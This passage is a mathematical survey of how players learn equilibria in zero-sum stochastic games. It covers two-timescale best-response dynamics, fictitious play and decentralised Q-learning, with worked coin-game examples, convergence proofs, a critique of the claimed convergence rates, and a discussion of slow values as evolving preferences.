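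### Players who learn at different speeds

In some games neither algorithm settles. In one that Shapley published in 1964, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3, and a player earns 1 if the opponent's number comes next after her own, with 1 following 3. The only equilibrium is for both to play each number a third of the time. If both follow the smooth best-response dynamic with little noise, their play can cycle forever.

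In the 2003 paper, Leslie and Collins break this cycle by making one player's strategy change more slowly than the other's. The faster player then always responds to the slower player's current strategy. Suppose that both use exact best responses and that the slower player starts by playing 1 with probability 60%, and 2 and 3 with probability 20% each. The faster player chooses 3, to which the best response is 2, so the slower player moves toward 2. When her probabilities of playing 1 and 2 are both 43%, the faster player switches to 1, and she moves toward 3. After about 0.59 units of time, the slower player plays each number a third of the time. If she drifts away from this mix, the faster player responds at once, and her best response brings her back. When both players move at the same speed, each is still responding to what the other used to do, and they overshoot.

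Leslie and Collins prove convergence in this game with smooth responses. They also prove it for a version of matching pennies with any number of players, in which each player wants to match the next, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. In both proofs the faster players have a single resting point for each strategy of the slower ones. Partnership games with three or more players can violate this condition, because the fast players may have several ways to coordinate, so different speeds are not a general remedy.

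A difference in speed between players has different effects from a difference in speed within each player. When one player learns more slowly than another, her opponent has already responded to her strategy by the time she adjusts it, so the two have different roles even if the game is symmetric. This changes the path their strategies follow, and therefore the set of games in which they converge. When every player updates her estimates faster than her strategy, all players can follow the same rule, and the difference in speed only keeps their information accurate. In two-speed models of preferences, behaviour changes faster than tastes within each population, and the models do not require some people to learn faster than others.

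### Games with several states

Leslie and Collins's players face the same game in every round. In a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953, the players' actions in a state s determine both their rewards and the probability of each next state. Players discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a reward n steps ahead counts δⁿ times as much as one now. With δ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Leslie and colleagues multiply the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − δ, so a player who earns 1 in every step has a total payoff of 1.

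If the players had an estimate u of the discounted payoff from each state onward, they could treat the current state as a one-shot game. This is the auxiliary game, whose payoff to player 1 is

f(x) = (1 − δ)r(x) + δ × (average of u over the possible next states)

where x describes how the two players act in the current state and r(x) is the immediate reward. In a zero-sum game, player 2 receives −f(x), so one estimate per state is enough.

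Consider a coin game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they match. After a match on heads, they sit out one blank round in which nobody earns anything, and then return to the coin game. After any other result they play the coin game again. With δ = 0.5, the auxiliary payoffs to player 1 in the coin state are:

- 0.5 + 0.5u(blank) for a match on heads
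- 0.5 + 0.5u(coin) for a match on tails
- 0.5u(coin) if they do not match

Shapley's value iteration starts from any estimates, finds the value of the auxiliary game in each state, takes these values as the new estimates, and repeats. Starting from zero gives:

| Round | u(coin) | u(blank) | Largest error | Heads in the auxiliary equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.438 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.219 | 57% |
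| 2 | 0.339 | 0.125 | 0.099 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.195 | 0.025 | 56% |

The true values are 0.438 and 0.219. The method works because it is a contraction. If every estimate changes by at most d, every auxiliary payoff changes by at most δd, and so does the value of every auxiliary game. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most δ. Shapley proved that the limit is unique and that players who use equilibrium strategies of the final auxiliary games are in equilibrium in the whole stochastic game.

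### Why learning is harder with several states

Value iteration computes an equilibrium by solving every auxiliary game at every iteration, whereas players who learn would adjust their strategies gradually. Suppose the blank round were a second game that the players were still learning to play. Each change in how they played it would change what a match on heads is worth in the coin game, and so might change the best response there. The coin game would in turn affect the second game. The convergence proof for zero-sum games described near the start assumes fixed payoffs, but here the payoffs keep changing.

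A natural remedy is for players to calculate the exact future payoff of their current strategies at every moment. Steven Perkins analysed this in a 2013 thesis and could show convergence only when players are sufficiently impatient. Fast value estimates like those Leslie and Collins used would have much the same effect, since they would also track current strategies. Tracking current strategies gives players accurate information in a one-shot game, but in a stochastic game it also means that every change in play in one state immediately changes the payoffs in other states.

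Another option is to treat each complete plan for the stochastic game as a single action in one large game. The standard results then apply, but mixing between plans is not the same as mixing at each visit to a state. Leslie and colleagues give the example of a lone player who can either earn 0 and stay where she is, or earn 1 and risk a one-half chance of falling into a state that pays −4 forever. With δ = 0.9, never taking the risk is worth 0 and always taking it is worth −3.1. If she tosses a coin once to choose between these plans, she expects −1.5. If she tosses it at every step, she expects −2.6, because she will probably take the risk sooner or later. Unlike in a one-shot game, payoffs are therefore not linear in the probability of an action, and earlier convergence results do not carry over.

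Other procedures for zero-sum stochastic games existed before 2020, but Leslie and colleagues found them unsatisfactory as models of learning. One required players to solve a linear program at every step, and another depended on very specific starting beliefs. Borkar proposed a third in 2002, which also used two speeds and needed less information but had weaker guarantees.

### Slow values and fast strategies

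Leslie and colleagues let the value estimates move slowly instead, so that each auxiliary game is nearly fixed while the players learn it. For every state s and player i, their equations (3.1) and (3.2) are, in slightly simplified notation:

(3.1) uₛ′ = (fₛ(xₛ) − uₛ)/t

(3.2) xₛⁱ′ = BRₛⁱ − xₛⁱ

Here xₛⁱ is player i's mixed strategy in state s, and BRₛⁱ is a best response to the opponent's strategy in that state's auxiliary game. Strategies follow the usual best-response dynamic, closing the gap to the best response at a constant proportional rate of 1. The value estimate closes its gap to the current auxiliary payoff at a proportional rate of 1/t, which makes it the average of the auxiliary payoffs so far. At t = 100, the strategy's rate is 100 times the estimate's.

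The players need to know the rewards, the transition probabilities and each other's strategies, but they never have to solve a game or calculate the true payoff of a strategy. Both players use the same estimates, whereas in Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) each player keeps her own.

Leslie and colleagues argue that setting each estimate equal to the current auxiliary payoff would immediately change the auxiliary payoffs, so the estimates would still be inconsistent. A player who knows that neither the estimate nor the auxiliary payoff is the true value has reason to move the estimate only part of the way towards the payoff.

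### Why play converges

The proof begins by showing that the estimates change more and more slowly. All payoffs lie within a fixed range, so an estimate never differs from its target by more than the width of that range, and (3.1) divides this difference by t. The changes in the auxiliary games therefore slow down too.

Next comes the measure used in the proof for fixed zero-sum games, the players' total possible gain from switching to best responses, which Leslie and colleagues call energy:

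w = max f(ρ₁, x₂) − min f(x₁, ρ₂)

where player 1 chooses ρ₁ to get the maximum and player 2 chooses ρ₂ to get the minimum. If the auxiliary game were fixed, w would follow w′ = −w. This depends on the game being zero-sum. As each player moves toward a best response, the best payoff available to the other changes, and both changes involve the payoff from the two best responses played against each other. In w′ that payoff appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In other games the two players' payoffs need not cancel, and w may not fall.

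Changes in the estimates can push w up again, but only by 2δ times the speed of the fastest-moving estimate. If the width of the payoff range is 1, then

w′ ≤ −w + 2δ/t

so w eventually falls at least as fast as about 2δ/t. With δ = 0.9, it is at most about 0.018 at t = 100. The difference between the players' auxiliary payoff and the value of the auxiliary game is never more than w. The players are therefore soon averaging payoffs that are close to the values Shapley's method would compute.

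Shapley's contraction completes the argument. Let D be the largest gap, in any state, between the estimate and the value of the auxiliary game. In the state with that gap, the estimate moves toward the value at a rate of about D/t. The value can move away, because it depends on all the estimates, but at a rate of no more than about δD/t. Apart from the small error in play,

D′ ≤ −(1 − δ)D/t

and D goes to zero. The estimates then approach the true values, and the strategies approach the set of equilibria of the stochastic game. Guillaume Vigeral had proved a similar result in 2010 for estimates that move toward the exact values of the auxiliary games. Leslie and colleagues show that players who only follow best responses come close enough to those values.

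Only one line of the proof uses the best-response dynamic, so any other learning rule would also work if it brought play close to equilibrium in slowly changing auxiliary games.

### How slowly the estimates converge

In the accepted manuscript of the article, Theorem 3.1(ii) gives the rate at which the value estimates converge as 1/t. This is too fast. With one state and one action, nobody has anything to learn about an opponent, and (3.1) reduces to an equation for the error e in the estimate:

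e′ = −(1 − δ)e/t

Its solution is e(t) = e(1) × t^−(1−δ). With δ = 0.9, a quarter of the initial error remains at t = 10⁶, whereas a rate of 1/t would leave a millionth.

The theorem requires the initial estimates to lie between the smallest and largest possible rewards, which rules out error when there is only one reward. But the same slow decline occurs in larger games. Suppose the players start at an equilibrium with every estimate too high by the same amount. This shared error does not change any best response, so the players can stay at the equilibrium while the error shrinks as t^−(1−δ). In the coin game, estimates that are 0.2 too high at t = 1 are still 0.02 too high at t = 100, whereas they would be only 0.002 too high if the error shrank as 1/t.

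The final inequality in the manuscript's proof also points to a slower rate. It shows the gap shrinking by at least c/t times its own size, with c below 1, and this guarantees only t^−c. Convergence itself is not in doubt, but it can be extremely slow when players are patient:

| Discount factor | Error remaining at t = 10⁶ | How many times longer t must be to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4 |
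| 0.9 | 25% | 1,024 |
| 0.99 | 87% | about 10³⁰ |

Convergence is this slow because the rate is 1/t, not simply because the speeds are separated. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, prove convergence for any rate that steadily falls to zero, as long as its total over time is infinite (they also cover values and strategies that learn at the same speed). In the case with one action and δ = 0.9, a rate of 1/√t, which their theorem allows, would leave less than a hundred-millionth of the error at t = 10,000, compared with 40% under 1/t. But the auxiliary games would change faster, so the bound on w at that time would rise from about 0.0002 to about 0.02.

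The time t also does not always equal the number of rounds. In fictitious play, where each round changes beliefs less than the one before, beliefs follow the best-response dynamic only if t grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds. A million rounds then correspond to t of about 14, and with δ = 0.9 about 77% of an error in the estimates would remain. Leslie and colleagues did not prove that a discrete-time version of their dynamic converges. Baudin and Laraki proved that one does in zero-sum games, using a procedure that repeatedly halves the relative speed of the estimates.

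### Learning only in the current state

In equations (3.1) and (3.2), players adjust their strategies in every state at once, including states they are not in. Leslie and colleagues also give a more realistic version, in which time is continuous and the game moves from state to state as people play. In the current state, each player chooses a best response to her belief about the opponent and moves that belief at a constant rate toward the action she sees. Her beliefs about the opponent's play in other states do not change. The value estimates for every state still change at the rate 1/t, because players can calculate them without being in that state.

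Players must return to every state often enough to learn there. Leslie and colleagues therefore assume that the game can jump from any state to any other whatever the players do, and that the rates of these jumps are neither too high nor too close to zero. However much practice the players need, there is then a fixed length of time in which they will very likely get it in every state. Later on, the estimates hardly change over that length of time, so players can adjust to the current payoffs in all the auxiliary games before those payoffs change much.

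The guarantee is weaker than in the original version. For any small margin μ, in every sufficiently long run, the estimates and beliefs stay within μ of their correct values with probability above 1 − μ, except perhaps during the first fraction μ of the run. This does not rule out later departures in a single endless run.

In their discussion of this version, Leslie and colleagues compare the value estimates to evolving preferences. They suggest viewing the vector of estimates as a "preference parameter" in the auxiliary game, and cite Sandholm's 2001 model and Ely and Yilankaya's paper of the same year as precedents for changing it slowly. The proof does not rely on this comparison. It requires that the estimates eventually change slowly enough for play to settle, but can still move any distance in the long run.

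### A discount factor that moves slowest of all

The last version has three speeds. The players gradually become more patient, with a discount factor that follows

δ′ = (1 − δ)/(t log t)

so that 1 − δ shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Strategies adjust at a constant speed, value estimates at the rate 1/t, and the discount factor more slowly than either. If δ = 0.5 at t = 2, it reaches only 0.975 at t = 10⁶.

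The aim is to find the asymptotic value of a zero-sum stochastic game, the limit of its value as δ approaches 1. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that this limit exists, and Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman showed in 1981 that it is also the value when players care only about their long-run average payoff. Learning directly for long-run averages is harder, because no single step affects the average and a natural form of fictitious play can fail to converge. Leslie and colleagues prove that the value estimates in their three-speed dynamic approach the asymptotic value. To their knowledge, it was the first adaptive process to do so.

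Shapley's contraction weakens as the discount factor δ rises, so δ must not approach 1 too quickly. With one action, if 1 − δ shrank as 1/t from t = 2, the estimate would stop improving with 61% of its error left. The error goes to zero with the slower schedule that Leslie and colleagues chose, but starting from δ = 0.5 at t = 2, 35% of it remains at t = 10⁶ and 28% at t = 10¹².

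## 2020 to 2021: fictitious play and Q-learning with slowly changing values

The players studied by Leslie and colleagues share one set of value estimates and respond to each other's mixed strategies, which real players cannot see. In the same year, Muhammed Sayin, Francesca Parise and Asuman Ozdaglar proposed a more realistic rule in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*. Each player keeps her own estimates, sees only her opponent's actions, and learns only about the state she is in. She does not need to know that the game is zero-sum. A rule from the following year also works for players who never see their opponent's actions.

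Both rules rely on slowly changing values. But the two players estimate these values separately, and their estimates can add up to more than there is to win, so the proofs have to show that this error goes to zero.

### A belief, a Q-function and a greedy action

Each player keeps one table for her belief π̂ₛ about how the opponent plays in each state s, and another for her Q-function, where Q(s, a, b) is her estimate of the total discounted payoff from state s onward if she plays a and the opponent plays b. In both papers, the discount factor is γ and payoffs are not rescaled, so earning 1 in every round has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ).

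When the game is in state s, a player does three things:

1. She plays the action a with the highest average Q(s, a, b), weighting each b by her belief. This choice is greedy, because she ignores how it might affect what the opponent learns.
2. She sees the opponent's action b and moves her belief toward it: π̂ₛ ← π̂ₛ + α(b − π̂ₛ)
3. She revises her Q-function for every pair of actions in that state: Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + β(r(s, a, b) + γv̄(s, a, b) − Q(s, a, b))

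In the second step, b stands for the strategy of playing b with certainty. In the third step, r(s, a, b) is the immediate reward and v̄(s, a, b) is the average of her value estimates over the possible next states. Her value estimate v for a state is the payoff she expects there from her best action, given her belief. The step sizes α and β depend on how often the players have visited the state. Her tables for all other states do not change.

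Suppose that in the coin game from the previous section, with γ = 0.5, player 1's Q-function so far contains only immediate rewards, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and she believes that player 2 plays heads 60% of the time. She expects 0.6 from heads and 0.4 from tails, so she plays heads. Player 2 plays tails. If α = (c + 1)^−0.6 and β = (c + 1)^−0.9, then after about 100 visits α is 0.063 and β is 0.016. Her belief in heads falls from 60% to 56.2%, and two more tails in a row would make her switch to tails. Her Q-function hardly changes. A match on tails leads back to the coin game, which she values at 0.6, so the target for that entry is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, but the entry rises only from 1 to 1.005.

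### When the rule converges

By Theorem 4.3 of Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, the players' beliefs approach an equilibrium of the zero-sum stochastic game with probability 1, and their Q-functions approach the true ones, if two conditions hold:

- The players visit every state infinitely often.
- Both step sizes shrink to zero, each adds up to infinity, and β/α goes to zero.

Unlike in Borkar's theorem, the squares of the step sizes need not have a finite sum, because players who know the rewards and transition probabilities have no noise to average out.

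Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that players must keep returning to every state if each state can follow from every other within a limited number of rounds, whatever the players do. A route that depends on particular actions is not enough, because the players might stop using those actions. In the coin game, only a match on heads leads to the blank round, so the rules alone do not guarantee that the players will see it again. Leslie and colleagues had made the stronger assumption that the game can jump directly between any two states.

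In ordinary fictitious play, a belief is the plain average of past actions, which corresponds to α = 1/(c + 1). The theorem allows this, but the condition on β/α then requires β to shrink even faster. A step size of β = 1/(c ln c) would qualify, but such steps add up to less than 3 from the third visit to the millionth, compared with about 30 for β = (c + 1)^−0.9. To learn the values in a reasonable time, players therefore have to give recent actions more weight than a plain average would.

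### Two players who both expect to win

With a shared estimate, whatever player 1 expects to win, player 2 expects to lose, so every auxiliary game is zero-sum. With separate estimates, the auxiliary games need not be zero-sum. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 plays heads 60% of the time, while player 2 believes that player 1 plays heads 70% of the time. Counting only immediate rewards, player 1 expects to win 0.6 by playing heads, and player 2 expects to lose only 0.3 by playing tails. Their expected winnings add up to 0.3, although the game's actual payoffs add up to zero, because each player expects to outguess the other.

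These expectations enter the Q-functions. For any outcome that leads back to the coin game, the two players' targets add up to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 instead of zero. The auxiliary game is therefore no longer zero-sum, although the players' rewards in the underlying game still add up to zero. Fictitious play can fail to converge in such a game, as it does in Shapley's example with three numbers. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule in which players ignore each other's payoffs leads to equilibrium in every game.

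A 1982 rule by Koos Vrieze and Stef Tijs avoided the problem by having both players use a value calculated from one player's estimate. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar mention another solution, in which players also form beliefs about their own strategies and use both beliefs to value each state. This keeps the sum of the Q-functions at zero if it starts there. But the three researchers consider this solution unnatural, and instead prove that the discrepancy disappears without either method.

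### How the values come to cancel

Their proof first considers a single state and treats the Q-functions there as fixed, since they change so much more slowly than beliefs. Beliefs then approximately follow the best-response dynamic. Let h¹ and h² be the payoffs that the two players expect from their best responses, and let M be the largest absolute value of Q¹ + Q² over all pairs of actions in that state. The proof uses the function

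V = max(0, h¹ + h² − λM)

where λ is a number between 1 and 1/γ. V is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that falls along every path until it reaches zero and then stays there. When M = 0, it equals the energy that Leslie and colleagues used, the players' total possible gain from switching to best responses.

Under the best-response dynamic, the sum of expected payoffs follows

(h¹ + h²)′ = −(h¹ + h²) + (Q¹ + Q²)

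where the last term is evaluated at the two current best responses. In a zero-sum game that term is zero. Otherwise it can push the sum up, but never by more than M. Because λ is above 1, the sum is still falling when it reaches λM, so it cannot climb back above that level. Play may never settle in such a state, but in the long run the players' joint overestimate is at most λ times the discrepancy in their Q-functions.

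The upper bound on λ matters for the slow part of the proof. Adding the two players' updates of their Q-functions cancels the rewards and leaves

Q¹ + Q² ← Q¹ + Q² + β(γ × (average of v¹ + v² over next states) − (Q¹ + Q²))

Let M be the largest discrepancy in any state. The sum v¹ + v² is eventually at most about λM, and it is never below −M, because each player's best response earns at least as much as the strategy that the opponent expects from her. Every entry of Q¹ + Q² therefore moves toward a target that is at most about γλM in absolute value. This bound is smaller than M exactly when λ is below 1/γ. If γ = 0.8, for example, 1/γ is 1.25, so λ can be 1.1. A discrepancy of 1 then eventually falls to about 0.88, then to about 0.77, and so on toward zero. A suitable λ exists for every γ below 1, and the players don't need to know it.

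Once the discrepancy is gone, the rest of the argument is similar to the one for shared values. Player 1's estimate v¹ is never below the true value of her auxiliary game, and exceeds it by at most v¹ + v² + M, which now goes to zero. Her Q-function therefore follows Shapley's value iteration with a vanishing error, and converges to the correct values because that iteration is a contraction.

The proof also covers games that are nearly zero-sum. If the two players' rewards add up to at most d in absolute value in every outcome, the estimates end up within d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²) of the values that Shapley's method gives for each player's own rewards. This error bound is 12d when γ = 0.5 and 211d when γ = 0.9. If a casino took 0.01 from the players in every round, the bound would be 0.12 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

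### How long it might take

Theorem 4.3 gives no rate of convergence. Convergence can be slow, partly because the values update slowly. With β = 1/(c + 1), an error can shrink as slowly as c^−(1−γ), much as in the dynamic with shared values. If γ = 0.8, about a quarter of the error then remains after 1,000 visits to each state, and about 6% after a million.

Fictitious play, the fast part of the model, can itself converge slowly. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that under ordinary fictitious play in zero-sum games, the players' total possible gain from switching shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Reducing it to a tenth would then take about 100 times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with 10 actions per player in which the gain shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), so the same reduction takes about 1,000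 times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gain shrinks as t^(−1/k). With k = 4, each player has 20 actions, and reducing the gain to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

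These results also apply to the rule for stochastic games. With only one state, future payoffs add the same amount to every entry of the Q-function and do not affect choices. If α = 1/(c + 1) and the Q-function starts at the immediate rewards, the rule is then ordinary fictitious play. No single power of t is therefore a rate for all the games and step sizes that Theorem 4.3 covers. Other choices of α might avoid the worst cases, since the examples use plain averages.

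### Learning the rewards by trying things

So far, the players have known the rewards and the transition probabilities. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar also give a version for players who do not. Each sees the current state, her own reward and the opponent's action. She plays a best response most of the time, but with a small probability ε she picks an action at random. Her belief changes as before. Her Q-function changes only for the pair of actions that the players have just used, after she sees the next state s′:

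Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + β(r + γv(s′) − Q(s, a, b))

This resembles Q-learning, a method for a single learner that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan analysed in 1992. Random choices also help players keep visiting every state, because players will sometimes try any given sequence of actions by chance. For this, the game now needs only to have some sequence of actions that leads from each state to every other.

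The step size β now depends on how often the players have used that pair of actions in that state, so it can be much larger for a rare pair than for a common one. If each player has four actions and ε = 0.02, a pair that comes up only when both players explore occurs once in 40,000 visits, or about 25 times in a million. With α = (c + 1)^−0.51 and β = 1/(c + 1), the pair's next update after a million visits moves its entry 4% of the way to its target, while a single observation moves a belief by only 0.09%. The entry still changes slowly when averaged over many visits, but the proof works only if each update becomes small compared with α. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar therefore require β/α to go to zero even when the count for β is only a fixed fraction of the count for α. These step sizes satisfy that condition, but for the rare pair β remains larger than α until about 2.5 billion visits.

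Exploration also leaves a permanent error. A player counts the opponent's random moves in her belief, but values each state as if she herself would always choose the best action. Both players can therefore end up too optimistic. In the long run, no entry of a Q-function is wrong by more than

εD(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)²

where D is the sum of the two players' largest possible rewards, divided by 1 − γ. A second bound limits how much a player could gain by abandoning the strategy that her opponent believes she is playing. It is 2εD(1 + γ)²/(γ(1 − γ)³). With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

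| Discount factor | Error in the Q-function | Gain from changing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06D | 0.72D |
| 0.8 | 0.45D | 10D |
| 0.9 | 1.9D | 80D |

True and estimated values both eventually lie between −D/2 and D/2, so no error or gain can exceed D. At γ = 0.9, neither bound is tighter than this. Even at γ = 0.5, the bound on the Q-function is loose. In the coin game, where D is 4, it allows an error of 0.24 in values of around 1.

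Less exploration tightens the bounds but slows learning. A bound of 0.06D at γ = 0.9 would require an ε of about 0.0003. Even with two actions each, players would try some pairs of actions only once in 40 million visits. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar note that ε could shrink over time, which would remove the error in the limit if ε shrank at a suitable rate.

The true error can be much smaller than the bound. In the coin game, the exact equilibrium is still a resting point when players explore a little. Both players already mix heads and tails there, so they can offset random moves by choosing the other action slightly more often. Exploration causes more error in games where an equilibrium strategy never uses some actions.

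### Learning without seeing the opponent

A player who never sees her opponent's action b cannot form a belief about it or estimate Q(s, a, b), but she can still track how well each of her own actions does. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases a learning rule on this local Q-function, q(s, a), which is the average of Q(s, a, b) over the opponent's current strategy. Each player sees only the state and her own reward, knows an upper limit on the size of rewards, and need not know that she has an opponent.

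The local Q-function depends on the opponent's current play and the values of later states. It is the player's only evidence about the opponent, so it has to change fast. If the values of later states changed equally fast, she could not tell whether an action had become better because the opponent had changed or because she had revised those values. She therefore keeps a separate value estimate v(s) for each state and changes it slowly. The full Q-function, which she never calculates, then changes slowly too, since it consists of fixed rewards and these values.

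In state s, she chooses action a with a probability p(a) proportional to e^(q(s, a)/τ). This is the softmax rule, the same noisy choice as in Mukherjee and Roy's model, and τ is the temperature, or amount of noise. After receiving the reward r and seeing the next state s′, she updates the action she took:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α/p(a))(r + γv(s′) − q(s, a))

She also moves her value for state s toward the average of its local Q-values, weighted by her own choice probabilities:

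v(s) ← v(s) + β(Σ p(a)q(s, a) − v(s))

The rule caps α/p(a) at 1 so that the estimates stay bounded.

Dividing by p(a) keeps the estimates of rarely used actions from lagging, as in Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning.

Local Q-functions also may not correspond to any strategy the opponent could play. In the coin game, if only immediate rewards counted, heads and tails would each be worth the chance that player 2 plays them, so the two values would have to add up to 1. But player 1's estimates could both be 0.9 after some lucky rounds. Sayin and colleagues therefore add a term to the Lyapunov function for the squared distance between each player's local Q-function and one that matches an actual strategy. This term shrinks as e^(−2t) on the fast time scale. They also raise the threshold λM to λ(M + τ ln(n₁n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the players' numbers of actions, to allow for the noise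 in their choices.

Their Theorem 1 has two versions. If the temperature levels off at some positive τ∞, and some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other, then the error in the value estimates is eventually at most

τ∞ ln(n₁n₂) × (2 + λ − λγ)/((1 − λγ)(1 − γ))

for any λ between 1 and 1/γ, with n₁ and n₂ taken from the state where their product is largest. If the temperature goes to zero slowly enough, and the players can reach every state whatever they do, the values converge to the true ones. In both versions, weighted averages of the players' past strategies approach an equilibrium, or come close to one. The step sizes must meet a somewhat stronger condition than β/α going to zero, because a fast estimate can fall behind the slow ones in a state that players rarely visit. Powers such as c^−0.6 and c^−0.9 meet it.

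Both players follow the same rule with the same step sizes. In several earlier algorithms, one player had to learn more slowly than the other, so the players had to agree beforehand on who would be slow. In 2020, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues had called it an important open question whether learners in symmetric roles could have such guarantees.

The rule can also exploit a weak opponent, because the learner's average strategy approaches a best response if the opponent's strategy converges. Michael Littman's minimax-Q algorithm of 1994 lacks this property because it always assumes the opponent will minimise the learner's payoff. Suppose player 2 plays tails in every round of the coin game. With γ = 0.5, a player using the equilibrium strategy earns a total of 0.88, however predictable the opponent is. A learner who adapts ends up playing tails too, and earns close to 2.

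### The experiments

Both papers test their rules on games with randomly generated rewards and transition probabilities:

| Rule | States | Actions per player | Discount factor | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | not stated |
| Decentralised Q-learning | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Decentralised Q-learning, larger game | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | one plotted |

For fictitious play, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar used α = (c + 1)^−0.51 and β = 1/(c + 1). Both players' value estimates approached the equilibrium values in every state, and their sums approached zero. Players who had to learn the rewards and transitions, exploring with ε = 0.02, converged more slowly and with more noise. The error was far below the theoretical bound, which for these settings is 0.9D, or 90% of the largest error possible.

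Sayin and colleagues ran their smaller game with two temperature schedules. The value estimates converged to the neighbourhood of the equilibrium values when the temperature levelled off at 0.0002, and to the equilibrium values themselves when it went to zero. The variation between runs decreased over time in both cases. The larger game gave similar results.

The results support the theorem less than they appear to, because the temperature falls so slowly. The schedule that goes to zero starts at 0.07, is still at 0.066 after a million visits to a state, and would take about 10^98 visits to halve, so the players in that version learned at a practically constant temperature. For a constant 0.066, the theorem's bound on the error is about 2.2, in a game where no value can exceed 2.5. The estimates were accurate for some other reason, perhaps because noise in the two players' choices has opposite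 effects on the value of a zero-sum game. In the larger game, one version has a minimum temperature of 0.02 and the other has none, but the temperature would take about 10^363 visits to fall that far, so in practice the two versions differ only in their transition probabilities.

The schedule that levels off at 0.0002 has the opposite problem. Its error bound is small, about 0.007, but at such a low temperature a bad action can become so rare that the step size α/p(a) reaches its cap of 1. The proof applies only once the step size can no longer reach the cap, and with these settings the paper's condition guarantees that only after about 10^12,000 visits.

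The rewards in the smaller game are also very uneven. Sayin and colleagues scaled them by e^(s²), where s is the number of the state, so rewards in state 5 are typically about 8,000 times as large as in state 4, and larger still relative to the other states. In the first four states, almost all that matters to players is their chance of moving to state 5. The game therefore tests well whether players learn the value of future states, but it is only a weak test of whether they can learn several substantial games at once.

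The two papers also separate the speeds to very different degrees. After a million visits, the step size for the values in the fictitious-play experiment is nearly 900 times smaller than the one for the beliefs. In the Q-learning experiments, the fast step size is α = c^−0.9 and the slow one is β = 1/c, so the ratio β/α is c^−0.1. After a million visits, the slow step size is only four times smaller than the fast one, and it would take 10 billion visits to become ten times smaller.

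## Are slowly learned values like slowly evolving preferences?

Both learning rules converge because values change more slowly than play. Their designers justify this difference in speed partly by pointing to economics, and three of their papers cite the same two works from 2001: Sandholm's model and Ely and Yilankaya's paper on unobserved preferences. The comparison helps explain what slow values do, but the proofs do not depend on it. It also leaves out differences that matter when a game has more than one equilibrium.

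### Three versions of one sentence

Each paper makes the comparison in one sentence of its main text, and the wording varies. In *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar call the slower update of Q-functions "consistent with the literature on evolutionary game theory". They do not explain which part of their rule corresponds to a preference.

Sayin and colleagues go further in their 2021 Q-learning paper, calling the slow update "natural" because agents tend to change their strategies faster than their estimates. They describe this tendency as "observed" in evolutionary game theory. They also give a technical reason for the slow update, which is that slow values make the game in each state depend less on the players' current strategies.

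Ozdaglar and colleagues connect learned values to preferences in their review for the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians. They write that evolutionary game theory "postulates" that choices change more readily than preferences, and that one can view Q-functions as "slowly evolving player preferences".

Sandholm assumes, rather than observes, that preferences evolve more slowly than behaviour. He builds this in through condition (E), which keeps behaviour in equilibrium at every moment, and describes the condition as expressing an intuition. The support for it is the argument from population turnover, not measurement. Ely and Yilankaya's model provides even less evidence that preferences are slower. Heifetz and colleagues class it with studies of whether a given population is stable, rather than studies of how populations change. Commenting on an earlier version, Sandholm thought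 the model required too little stability of behaviour when preferences are fixed, which is the fast half of a two-speed model.

Both of the cited works are also about tastes. The 2021 sentence therefore turns an assumption about tastes into an observation about estimates.

### What the theorems use

The papers' sentences run together three claims:

- People really do change their choices faster than they change what they value.
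- Economists already accept models in which people do so.
- The proof of convergence requires values to change more slowly than play.

Only the claim about the proof matters to the theorems. In fictitious play, each entry of the Q-function moves by β times its distance from its target, or α × (β/α) × distance, where α is the step size for beliefs. The distance is bounded because rewards are bounded, so when β/α goes to zero, the Q-function hardly moves while beliefs adjust. The proof can then treat each state's game as fixed, and it uses no other fact about why values are slow. As Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar point out, the conditions on step sizes are properties of the rule and don't further restrict the game.

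If psychologists found that people revise their values as fast as their habits, the theorem would still hold for a computer programmed with the right step sizes. A finding that people always change their choices 100 times as fast as their values would support the comparison with preferences, but it would not satisfy the theorem, which requires the ratio α/β to grow without limit. Population turnover gives no reason for the ratio to keep growing.

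The claim about people affects what the theorem means. Ozdaglar and colleagues complain that many algorithms for stochastic games compute an equilibrium but do not describe how self-interested players would learn. They want to know whether natural, decentralised adaptation can lead to equilibrium, and they offer their own rules as a first step towards showing that it can. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar apply the same standard to Vrieze and Tijs's 1982 rule and object that its way of updating values is not natural. If slow values are not natural either, the theorem is still true but explains less about how real players might reach equilibrium.

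### What values and preferences have in common

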